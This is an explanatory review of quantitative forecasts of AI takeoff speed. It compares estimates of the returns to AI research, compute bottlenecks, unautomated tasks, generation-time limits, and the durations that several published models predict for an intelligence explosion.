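Cunningham and colleagues estimate, without dividing research into tasks, that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research about 9% more productive. For acceleration to be self-sustaining, each point would need to raise productivity by 15%.

The threshold calculation assumes that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the returns to research are 1. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the natural log of efficiency. Software progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if each point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

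The estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to about 9% per point over that range. To reach the threshold over the same range, research would have had to become about nine times as productive.

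The average gain per point over the period was therefore probably below 15%, especially as engineering is only part of research. But the average could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain over those points would have averaged 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

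The threshold also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, all else equal, the required gain would fall to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. The conclusion that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration therefore relies on one of the lower estimates of algorithmic progress.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using companies' spending on running AI for research to estimate the gain. In this method, the gain per index point equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI, multiplied by a number that describes how well a better model replaces extra copies. Older studies put that number between 0.15 and 0.3, so a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI for the gain to reach 15% per index point. No public data show the current share, but Cunningham and colleagues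 think companies still spend little on running AI compared with staff and experiments.

### What AI companies have measured

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of their own research, and most show AI's contribution increasing rapidly. Few of these measurements can be converted into r or a gain per index point.

Self-reported speed is the simplest measure. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, well above the 1.4- to 2-fold gains in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers. Part of the gap could reflect better tools and more suitable work at Anthropic, but people may also misjudge their own speed. Anthropic's count of merged code doesn't rely on people's judgment of their own speed, but more code can contain less useful work per line.

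Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This comparison is closer to a test of research taste, but it doesn't show how much faster research would go if Claude made all the decisions, because a slightly better choice may save anywhere from an hour to a month.

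Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic tried to measure automation directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). They divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. According to Anthropic, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks and published only totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings for individual tasks.

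These totals allow a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. If the share of work that people lead fell from about 99% to 74% in six months, it shrank at a rate of roughly 0.6 a year. Attributing 46% of this to software, as he does for time horizons, gives capability returns of about 0.8 instead of 3.45. This suggests that capability could also be the bottleneck, but it doesn't refute his estimate, because leading a task is a higher standard than being able to do it and six months is a short period.

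OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can grow that much only if it starts at 1% or less, so the increase largely reflects how little OpenAI used before. The increase also means research effort may have grown much faster than staff numbers. If software progress didn't speed up to match, the returns to research would be lower than estimates based on staff numbers imply.

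In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In company tests described by Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging.

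Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI, along with the training compute of models released since 2024. They also propose randomised trials that give only some teams a more capable model, which would measure the gain per index point directly. Companies could randomly vary each team's staff and experimental compute to learn how well one can replace the other. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

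## What can slow each loop: experiments, unautomated tasks and delays

Even if the returns to research are high enough for AI progress to accelerate, progress could stall for lack of something that extra AI labour doesn't provide. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and people have to do whatever AI can't. It also takes months to train a frontier model and years to build a chip factory.

### Can AI labour replace experiments?

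Once AI does the research, research labour could become plentiful without new chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's computing power for running AI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that is one researcher's daily work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, assuming that expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as current models. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, so research labour could grow more than a thousandfold.

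The effect on research depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ from AI companies' behaviour. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each observation covers one company in one year and includes estimates of its staff, wages, chip rental prices and research compute.

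Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' time, so a company trying to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher. The easier it is to replace labour with compute, the larger this change will be. In a CES function,

K/H = constant × (w/p)^σ

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. In the data, compute per employee rose nearly sixfold whenever wages doubled relative to the price of compute. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute would be strong substitutes.

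However, researchers may need larger experiments as frontier models grow, because a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. They calculate this number by dividing research compute by training compute and adjusting for what researchers can learn from smaller runs.

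Each unit of computation became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't easily use more staff instead. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

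The next table shows research output when AI labour increases and compute stays fixed. For illustration, we assume labour and compute both start at 1 and have equal weight. The middle row uses Whitfill and Wu's result with a different method of calculating compute prices.

| Version | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 4.6 | About 330 | No limit |
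| Research compute, different prices | 0.89 | 2.9 | About 16 | About 300 |
| Frontier-scale experiments | Treated as 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If labour had a weight of 0.3 instead, ten times the labour would give 2.9 in the first row and still 1 in the last.

Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, a software-only explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI's help. Their two main estimates therefore lead to opposite conclusions.

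### How reliable are the two estimates?

Neither estimate is strong evidence. If the version with raw compute were correct, adding the size of training runs shouldn't change σ, but it lowers σ from 2.58 to about zero. The result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu measure prices. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, while 2.58 is above it.

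The frontier-scale version has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in every year, based on one report of OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant. They acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Because research compute is always a third of training compute, the calculation can only measure how staff numbers changed with prices. If companies actually ran fewer frontier-scale experiments per year as training runs grew, and made up for it with more staff, the data would not show the substitution that Whitfill and Wu are trying to measure.

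Davidson considers milder bottlenecks in his post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. If ρ is −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. At that speed, a year of progress at the old pace would still take only 12 days.

In the discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reader replied that even this value may be too pessimistic, because the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this persuasive for raw compute but less so for experiments near the frontier. Raw compute per researcher has grown enormously, but the number of frontier-scale experiments per researcher may have changed much less.

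### Cheaper, smaller and better experiments

Better software could reduce the compute each experiment needs as well as increase the supply of AI labour. Eth and Davidson point out that algorithmic improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If doubling software efficiency doubles both the AI workforce and the number of experiments that fit on the same chips, the two inputs grow in proportion. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and progress accelerates as long as λ is greater than β.

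This solution fails if experiments have to match the scale of the newest model. More efficient algorithms let a company train a more capable model on the same chips, but a test at that model's scale takes up as large a share of the chips as before. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether researchers need to test ideas at that scale or only at a fixed level of ability.

Researchers could also learn more from small experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the compute were as informative as one at full scale, a company could run a thousand times as many. A one-time gain of this size would speed up research but not remove the bottleneck. Extra labour would stay useful only if AI kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

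Chan and colleagues cite scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and training data, as evidence that such predictions can work. But one of the laws they cite, from 2020, underestimated how much data to use as training runs grew, partly because the researchers had drawn conclusions from small models. Researchers corrected the error in 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that the correction made training about 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute.

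AI with better research taste could choose more promising experiments, which is how progress can accelerate without more chips in the AI Futures Model. Such AI might also use theory or ordinary software engineering to find improvements that need few experiments.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose trials in which companies randomly vary teams' staff and compute. These would avoid the main weakness of company histories, which is that staff, training runs and research budgets all grew together. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

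### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

Even if AI researchers found better algorithms without more experiments, they might need more training compute to benefit from those algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues examined an estimate that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without some of the main improvements from this period and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance.

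Together, the improvements the researchers tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped. They estimate from other studies that untested improvements add less than another factor of 10. At small scale, this leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

They then compared models of different sizes and found that most improvements helped by about the same factor at every size. The important exception was the change from LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one piece at a time, to transformers, the design behind modern language models. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach an easy performance target, but only a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder target, which took more compute to reach.

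Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the much larger models of 2023 and can account for a 3,360-fold gain. The change to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the corrected balance between model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7. Together, these make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Forecasters who divide progress into compute and software can count the same growth in compute twice. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute and several hundredfold at 2023 levels. This increase came from using the same invention in larger training runs, although it looks like six years of algorithmic progress.

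Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this with a simple equation. Forecasters usually assume that AI capability C is the product of algorithm quality A and training compute T. Cunningham and colleagues replace this with

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T stays at 10 and A rises from 5 to 1,000. C rises from 50 to 10,000 in the usual equation, but only from 50 to 100 in the new one. Once C reached 100, any better algorithms found in a software-only explosion would be useless until someone built more chips.

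Gundlach and colleagues' results depend on a large extrapolation. Their biggest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the models of 2023. They also don't know exactly which training methods developers used. The small-scale experiments are good evidence that the usual equation is wrong, but much weaker evidence about how much progress would remain with fixed compute.

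Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because companies were building ever larger models. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for different improvements, but nobody knows how many exist.

The need for experiments and the need for larger training runs slow mainly the software loop. The chip loops can ease both constraints by supplying more compute. But if experiments have to be as large as frontier training runs, extra chips allow more experiments only if the company's training runs grow by a smaller proportion than its chip supply.

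### Tasks that people still have to do

A shortage of human labour can hold back research and ordinary production even if chips are abundant. In Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), production depends on "weak links", tasks that can limit the whole result when they are done badly or slowly. For example, computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, so the largest gains will arrive late.

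Software, for example, accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between software and everything else is 0.5, an infinite supply of software would multiply output by 1/(1 − 0.02), an increase of about 2%, because other inputs would then limit production.

This calculation keeps the list of automated tasks the same, but AI can have a much larger effect by taking over tasks from people. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. The benefit of automating a task therefore grows over time.

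Jones and Tonetti's forecasts vary greatly with how fast they assume AI will advance. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports one forecast in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and explosive growth might not be noticeable until after 2100. In their fastest scenario, economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, predicts growth of at least 30% by then because he expects automation to happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider. Weak links can delay growth for decades if automation is slow, but their existence doesn't mean that it will be slow.

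Benjamin Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to research. The speed-up in a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at those tasks and how strong the bottlenecks are. The same AI can therefore speed up research on software and on cancer treatments by very different amounts.

### Automating fast enough to stay ahead

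Chan and colleagues note that the multi-sector model allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks between tasks if AI automates both software and hardware research fast enough. Speed matters because, in the Full Takeoff Model's production function, the tasks people still do limit research output even with unlimited AI labour. The limit is 8 times the original level when people do half the tasks, 1,000 times when they do a tenth and a million times when they do a hundredth.

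If automation stops at 50%, extra AI labour soon achieves almost nothing. But if the human share halves every year, the limit rises eightfold every year. AI labour can then keep speeding up research if it grows fast enough to make use of the higher limit.

Even this steady automation wouldn't make growth accelerate forever. If research effort rises eightfold a year and r is 1, software efficiency eventually also rises eightfold a year. For the growth rate to keep rising, AI progress has to make the human share shrink faster and faster, or AI has to take over the last tasks completely. A forecast of explosive growth therefore needs assumptions about both how many tasks AI can do today and how AI progress affects the pace of automation.

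Chan and colleagues note that little data exists on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will hold back progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. If people do this work while AI does everything else, debugging could hold up a whole project. The failures don't show how long the bottleneck will last, because AI has been improving quickly at research tasks.

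Unautomated tasks can slow every loop. They would probably slow the software loop least and the chip quantity and economic loops most, because those two depend on robots as well as better AI.

### How long one trip around a loop takes

Some steps in a feedback loop take time no matter how much labour is available. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time for one trip around a loop its *generation time*. Generation times differ greatly between the loops in AI development.

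| Step | Approximate time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning the tools and instructions around an AI model | Seconds | Ord |
| Putting a better AI model to work in its developer's research | Almost none | Chan and colleagues |
| Training a frontier model | 3 months or more | Chan and colleagues |
| Producing as many AI chips as already exist | 12 months | Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill |
| Building a chip factory | 2–5 years | Davidson |
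| Increasing AI's use across the economy from 20% to over 95% of tasks | 10 years | Davidson |
| Developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on chips | Decades | Ord |

Chan and colleagues expect most hardware improvements to depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Software loops can be much faster, but Ord doubts that the fastest ones could cause an explosion by themselves. An AI that keeps redesigning its own tools would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same.

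AI might shorten some of these delays. More efficient training reaches a given level of ability sooner, and developers can improve an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these methods can help. Better factory designs and robots could also speed up construction, but builders would still have to wait for equipment and assemble it.

### Why a minimum delay rules out infinite growth

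Ord's main result concerns equations that predict infinite technology in finite time. They assume continuous feedback, in which every small improvement immediately helps produce the next. In reality, an AI system has to finish part of its work before anyone can use the result.

He proves that growth in steps can reach infinity by a finite date only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
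2. The improvements add up to an unlimited total.

The second condition is easy to meet because the improvements don't have to get larger. The first condition is much harder to meet. If each trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit into any finite period, and finitely many finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI takes over the research. The AI runs on the faster computers, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table compares this case with one in which no doubling can take less than three months.

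| Doubling | Total improvement | Time elapsed with no minimum | Time elapsed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 4 times | 36 months | 36 months |
| 3rd | 8 times | 42 months | 42 months |
| 4th | 16 times | 45 months | 45 months |
| 5th | 32 times | 46.5 months | 48 months |
| 6th | 64 times | 47.25 months | 51 months |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 47.95 months | 63 months |

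Computer speed becomes infinite after four years without a minimum, but with the minimum, computers are only 32 times as fast by then. They continue to improve 16-fold every year, but this growth rate no longer rises.

Growth can keep speeding up without reaching infinity by any particular date if the generation time approaches zero too slowly. For example, if the first generation takes a year, the second takes half a year, the third takes a third of a year and so on, the total time still grows without limit.

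A fixed generation time also doesn't prevent acceleration if each generation brings a larger improvement than the last. Suppose every training run takes 90 days and successive runs multiply AI's abilities by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average time per doubling then falls from 90 days to 45, 22.5 and about 11.

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast software would improve after full automation of AI research if no other bottlenecks appeared. They assume that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, a figure based on an average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. The ninth doubling takes about 15 days, and at that pace efficiency would double six times during a three-month training run. Developers would have to shorten the runs, improve existing models or make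 each new model about 64 times as efficient as the last.

Ord doesn't find the absence of a singularity reassuring, because making research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year, even if research never accelerated again. He expects AI progress to speed up as automation shortens the loops, continue at a fast exponential pace once they can't get much shorter, and slow down as AI approaches some upper limit.

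Ord's result also makes it harder to recognise an explosion from early data. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is accelerating, but continuing that pattern wouldn't produce infinite growth. Researchers would also need to know how the generation time was changing, so he suggests governments might require companies to report it.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

Adding more researchers can't always remove a delay, because some problems have to be solved one after another. The standard research equation uses λ to account for duplicated work, but λ stays constant however many researchers there are, so unlimited labour still produces unlimited speed in that equation. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit on how much research can happen in parallel, based on work by the economist Philip Trammell.

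With this limit, strong past returns to research don't guarantee an explosion. Economists measured those returns when research labour was growing far more slowly than it would after full automation. Chan and colleagues note that the standard equation has mostly been tested on growth rates of a few percent a year and may not hold for much larger increases in labour.

A forum post about *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the limit applies to technological progress. An economy could still grow rapidly by building more robots with existing technology, because several factories can produce robots at the same time even if each invention has to wait for the one before it. Construction and resource supply would then cause their own delays to economic growth.

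### How the models represent these limits

Most models include at least one of these limits, but often in only one part of the economy.

| Model | Experimental compute | Tasks that AI can't do | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Included in software research | Included in production and both kinds of research, with σ about 0.67 | Hardware improvements take time to reach the stock of chips, but AI adoption is immediate |
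| GATE | No separate input, because research depends on money | Included in production, with σ about 0.61 | Rapid hardware expansion costs more, but AI adoption is immediate |
| Davidson and Houlden | Fixed, with σ = 1 between labour and compute | None, because AI already does all the research | Retraining included in one version |
| AI Futures Model | Grows on a preset path, with σ about 0.87 between coding labour and compute | Included in coding, with σ about 0.33 | Training time included since August 2026 |
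| Multi-sector model | Absent | σ = 1 in the main condition, with stronger bottlenecks in another version | Absent from the condition for explosive growth |

Training delays have only a modest effect in the two software models that include them. None of the five models makes the benefit of an algorithm depend on the size of the training run.

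## Why the predicted durations differ

Published takeoff forecasts range from under a year to two decades, but they measure different things.

| Forecast | Start | End | Automation at the start | Compute | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of cognitive tasks | 20% of all tasks, perhaps 40% of AI research | Grows with research and spending | Median of 2.9 years |
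| Davidson's best guess for what follows | AGI | Superintelligence | All cognitive tasks | Growing quickly | Less than 1 year |
| GATE | AI performs 10% of tasks | All tasks | 10% of tasks | Chosen by the planner | Most tasks within two decades |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI can do all AI research | 3 or 10 years of progress at the recent pace | All AI research | Fixed | 57% chance of 3 years and 18% chance of 10 years within one year |
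| AI 2027 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | All coding | Fixed | About 1 year |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | All coding, some research taste | Preset path | Median of about 5 years |
| Multi-sector simulation | AI does all software research | Infinite output | All software research, 5% of other sectors | Grows with research and output | Within 6 years |
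| Chan and colleagues | AI can do all AI research | Software progress ten times as fast | All AI research | Fixed | About 1.5 years |

GATE's result is the loosest in the table. Epoch AI considers the model more useful for studying general patterns than for precise predictions.

### Different stretches of progress

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different periods. The Full Takeoff Model's 2.9-year takeoff ends when AI can do all cognitive tasks, at or after the point where the software-only forecasts begin. A three-year takeoff by Davidson's definition could therefore include a software explosion in its last year or lead straight into one.

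In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "takeoff" for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden report that Bostrom found a transition of days or weeks plausible. Davidson's comparable figure is less than a year, not three years. Davidson studied an earlier period because he thinks the more important disagreement is about how long AI will be hugely useful but still below human level.

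Forecasts look more alike when they cover similar periods. Davidson and Houlden think their starting AI is probably closest to the superhuman coder in AI 2027, which matches the best people at coding but has weaker research taste. They give an 18% chance of ten years of progress in one year, which is roughly their chance of reaching superintelligence in that time. The AI Futures Model gives a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year. The Automated Coder is a weaker starting point but gets more compute as takeoff proceeds, and these offsetting differences partly explain why the two figures are close. AI 2027 still predicts a faster takeoff than either, with about a year as the typical case.

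The choice of tasks can change the predicted duration even within one model. In the Full Takeoff Model, the median time for AI to go from being able to perform 20% of tasks to 100% is 2.9 years for the general economy and 4.3 years for AI research. Measuring AI's actual use instead of its abilities can change the duration much more. Davidson considers the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to the economy and AI being able to kill everyone. He expects this gap to be many years shorter than the model implies, because businesses may be slow to adopt AI. The gap could even be negative, meaning that AI could kill everyone before it adds $10 trillion a year.

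"Full automation of AI research" can also mean different things. Davidson and Houlden point out that it could increase research labour tenfold or 100,000-fold, depending on how good the AI is and how many copies a company can run. They chose a 900-fold increase. Starting with a much smaller increase would make the explosion look slow at first, while starting with a much larger one would leave out progress that earlier AI had already made during the explosion.

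AI 2027 estimates that a superhuman coder would make research 5 times as fast and a superhuman AI researcher would make it 417 times as fast. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the initial speed halves the time all later progress takes. If nothing else changed, starting from the superhuman researcher instead of the coder would therefore make the same amount of further progress take about one eightieth of the time.

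Some forecasts also end at a broader set of capabilities than others. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in mathematics or cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general. AI can quickly test a change to its own code and learn from the result, but feedback in biology is slower and more expensive. The predicted time to superhuman AI research could therefore be much shorter than the time to superhuman ability at virtually all cognitive tasks, even if both models include the same software progress.

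### Fixed and growing compute

Forecasts for the same period can still differ because of compute. Suppose AI does all research and its labour is the only research input. The equation for software progress then gives

g′/g = λ g_C + (λ − β) g

Here g is the growth rate of software, g′ is how quickly that rate changes, and g_C is the growth rate of compute. The term λ g_C is the extra speed from running more AI researchers on more chips. The term (λ − β) g is the effect of the software loop, which speeds up progress if r is above 1 and slows it if r is below 1.

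The following illustration uses λ = 0.6 and an initial g of 3 a year, which means software initially improves about 20-fold a year. This value of g is about three times the recent rate by one measure. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, a rate of about 0.94 a year.

The calculation assumes that compute either stays fixed or grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the world's AI computing power. It ends when effective compute has increased a millionfold, which is roughly how far above their starting point Davidson and Houlden place AI 2027's superintelligent AI researcher. Its results are not forecasts, because it holds r constant and leaves out experiments, training delays and limits to software.

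| r | Compute | g after one year | Time to a millionfold increase in effective compute | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Fixed | 4.3 | 2.5 years | g becomes infinite after 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | Grows 3.3-fold a year | 10.9 | 1.4 years | g becomes infinite after 1.7 years |
| 0.7 | Fixed | 1.7 | 44 years | g falls towards zero |
| 0.7 | Grows 3.3-fold a year | 2.9 | 3.4 years | g settles at about 2.8 |

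With r at 1.2, β is 0.5 and λ − β is 0.1. The software loop initially raises g at 0.1 × 3, or 0.3 a year. Growing compute raises it at 0.6 × ln 3.3, or about 0.72 a year. At first, new chips therefore contribute more than twice as much acceleration as the software loop, even though the loop could produce an explosion without them.

With r at 0.7, the software loop slows progress at an initial rate of about 0.77 a year. New chips almost exactly offset this. As g falls, the slowdown weakens, until the two effects balance when g is about 2.8.

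Compute growth shortens takeoff most when the software loop is weak. It cuts the time to the end point by less than half when r is 1.2, but from 44 years to 3.4 years when r is 0.7. A model with fixed compute can show whether software progress would accelerate by itself, but if it would not, the model can greatly overestimate how long takeoff would last if the world keeps adding chips.

A faster start reduces the effect of growing compute. If g starts at 8 a year and r is 1.2, the time to the end point is 0.94 years with fixed compute and 0.7 years with growing compute. If g starts at 1, the times are 7.5 and 2.4 years. Tadepalli holds compute fixed because he thinks it is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop on the short timescales that people worry about. His reasoning works well for an explosion that starts fast, but less well for one that takes several years to build up.

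Compute growth matters more when research depends on experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's version, research needs labour and experimental compute in equal proportions, so the last term of the equation becomes (λα − β) g, where α is 0.5. Their median values still give an r of 1.2, but λα − β is only 0.05. If g starts at 3 a year, it would become infinite after 6.7 years with fixed compute and after 2.4 years with growing compute.

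The date at which an equation reaches infinity is a poor measure of takeoff duration. Ord shows that growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity, for example if dA/dt is proportional to A log A. If this equation starts with the same growth rate and acceleration as the case with r at 1.2 and fixed compute, g after one year is 4.0 instead of 4.3, a difference that would be hard to detect. Effective compute increases a millionfold after 2.9 years instead of 2.5. But after 3.3 years, when g becomes infinite in the original case, g is only about 8 under this equation.

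Researchers could agree on that path and still disagree about whether to call it an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for any dramatic acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less.

### Are integrated models inherently slower?

Integrated models do not necessarily predict slower takeoffs than software-only models. They include factories, budgets and unautomated jobs, which can slow a takeoff, but they also include feedback loops that software-only models leave out, and these can speed it up.

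In the Full Takeoff Model, hardware delays and less productive parallel research add four years to Davidson's simple estimate, but AI's contribution to research and economic output then subtracts seven.

The growth equation also shows that adding chips can't slow software progress. In GATE, expanding compute quickly is expensive, so takeoff is slower than it would be if chips were easy to buy. But compute still grows in GATE, while Davidson and Houlden assume it stays constant.

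An integrated model could produce slower progress if companies in it moved chips out of research. Suppose they halved their research compute each year because serving customers was more profitable. With r at 1.2, this would slow software progress at a rate of about 0.42 a year, more than the 0.3 that the software loop initially adds, so progress would slow down even though r is above 1. A software-only model with fixed research compute would not include this effect.

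Progress after automation is slow in GATE for a different reason, which is that its research input is money, so the model leaves out the feedback in which better software speeds up research. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of including the economy.

The predicted durations also depend on whether a model explains compute growth or assumes a preset path. With r at 0.7, compute that grows at a constant rate keeps software progress going but doesn't make it accelerate forever. In the multi-sector model of Davidson and colleagues, automating 5% of every other sector adds about 0.33 to the 0.7 from software. The total of 1.03 is just above the threshold for explosive growth. AI progress would then help pay for and improve the chips that speed it up, but the acceleration could be very gradual this close to the threshold.

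The forecasts in the opening table that include growing compute tend to be longer than the others, mainly because they start earlier or run to a more distant end point. Once AI does all the research, progress should be faster if AI can also improve and pay for chips.

### Which assumptions matter most

The published sensitivity analyses each cover one model, and they measure different results. Davidson tested which factors change the time from 20% to 100% automation, while Tadepalli tested which factors determine whether software progress explodes. Neither ranking of factors applies to all the models.

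The illustration gives a rough comparison for the period after AI takes over research. The case with growing compute and r at 1.2 took 1.4 years to reach the end point. The next table starts from that case and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Time to the end point |
|---|---|
| Start with g at 1 or 8 a year | 2.4 or 0.7 years |
| Set r at 0.7 or 3 | 3.4 or 0.65 years |
| Hold compute fixed | 2.5 years |
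| End at a thousandfold or ten-billionfold increase | 1.0 or 1.6 years |

The choice of end point has little effect here because progress is accelerating quickly by then. It matters more if r is 0.7, when a thousandfold increase takes 1.7 years and a ten-billionfold increase takes 5.7.

An overall ranking also has to include the period before full automation and the limits the illustration leaves out. The order below is a judgement based on the size of each effect and how many of the forecasts it changes.

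| Rank | Assumption | Effect on duration | Effect on the chance of acceleration | Faster or more likely | Slower or less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interval and initial automation | Large | Small | Davidson and Houlden, late start | Full Takeoff Model, early start |
| 2 | Returns to software research, r | Large | Large | Eth and Davidson | AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs |
| 3 | σ between AI labour and experiments | Large if σ is near 0 | Large | Eth and Davidson | Erdil and Barnett |
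| 4 | Capability gap | Large before full automation | Small | Davidson, 4 OOMs | GATE, about 5.3 OOMs |
| 5 | Investment response | Moderate | Large if the software loop is weak | Davidson and colleagues | AI Futures Model, preset compute |
| 6 | Delays | Moderate | Can prevent infinite growth | Davidson and Houlden | Ord |
| 7 | Limits to software | Mostly affects distant end points | Determines how long acceleration lasts | Davidson and Houlden | Erdil and Barnett |

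The interval comes first because it affects every comparison between forecasts. Initial automation explains most of Davidson and Houlden's one-year results, which barely change if progress speeds up once and then stays at the faster pace. Whether progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over all research depends more on r than on either of these choices.

In Tadepalli's analysis, efficiency progress, which helps determine r, matters more than all his other inputs combined. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of his simulations. In Davidson's analysis, returns to software rank only fourth in importance, probably because people still do much of the research during the period he studies.

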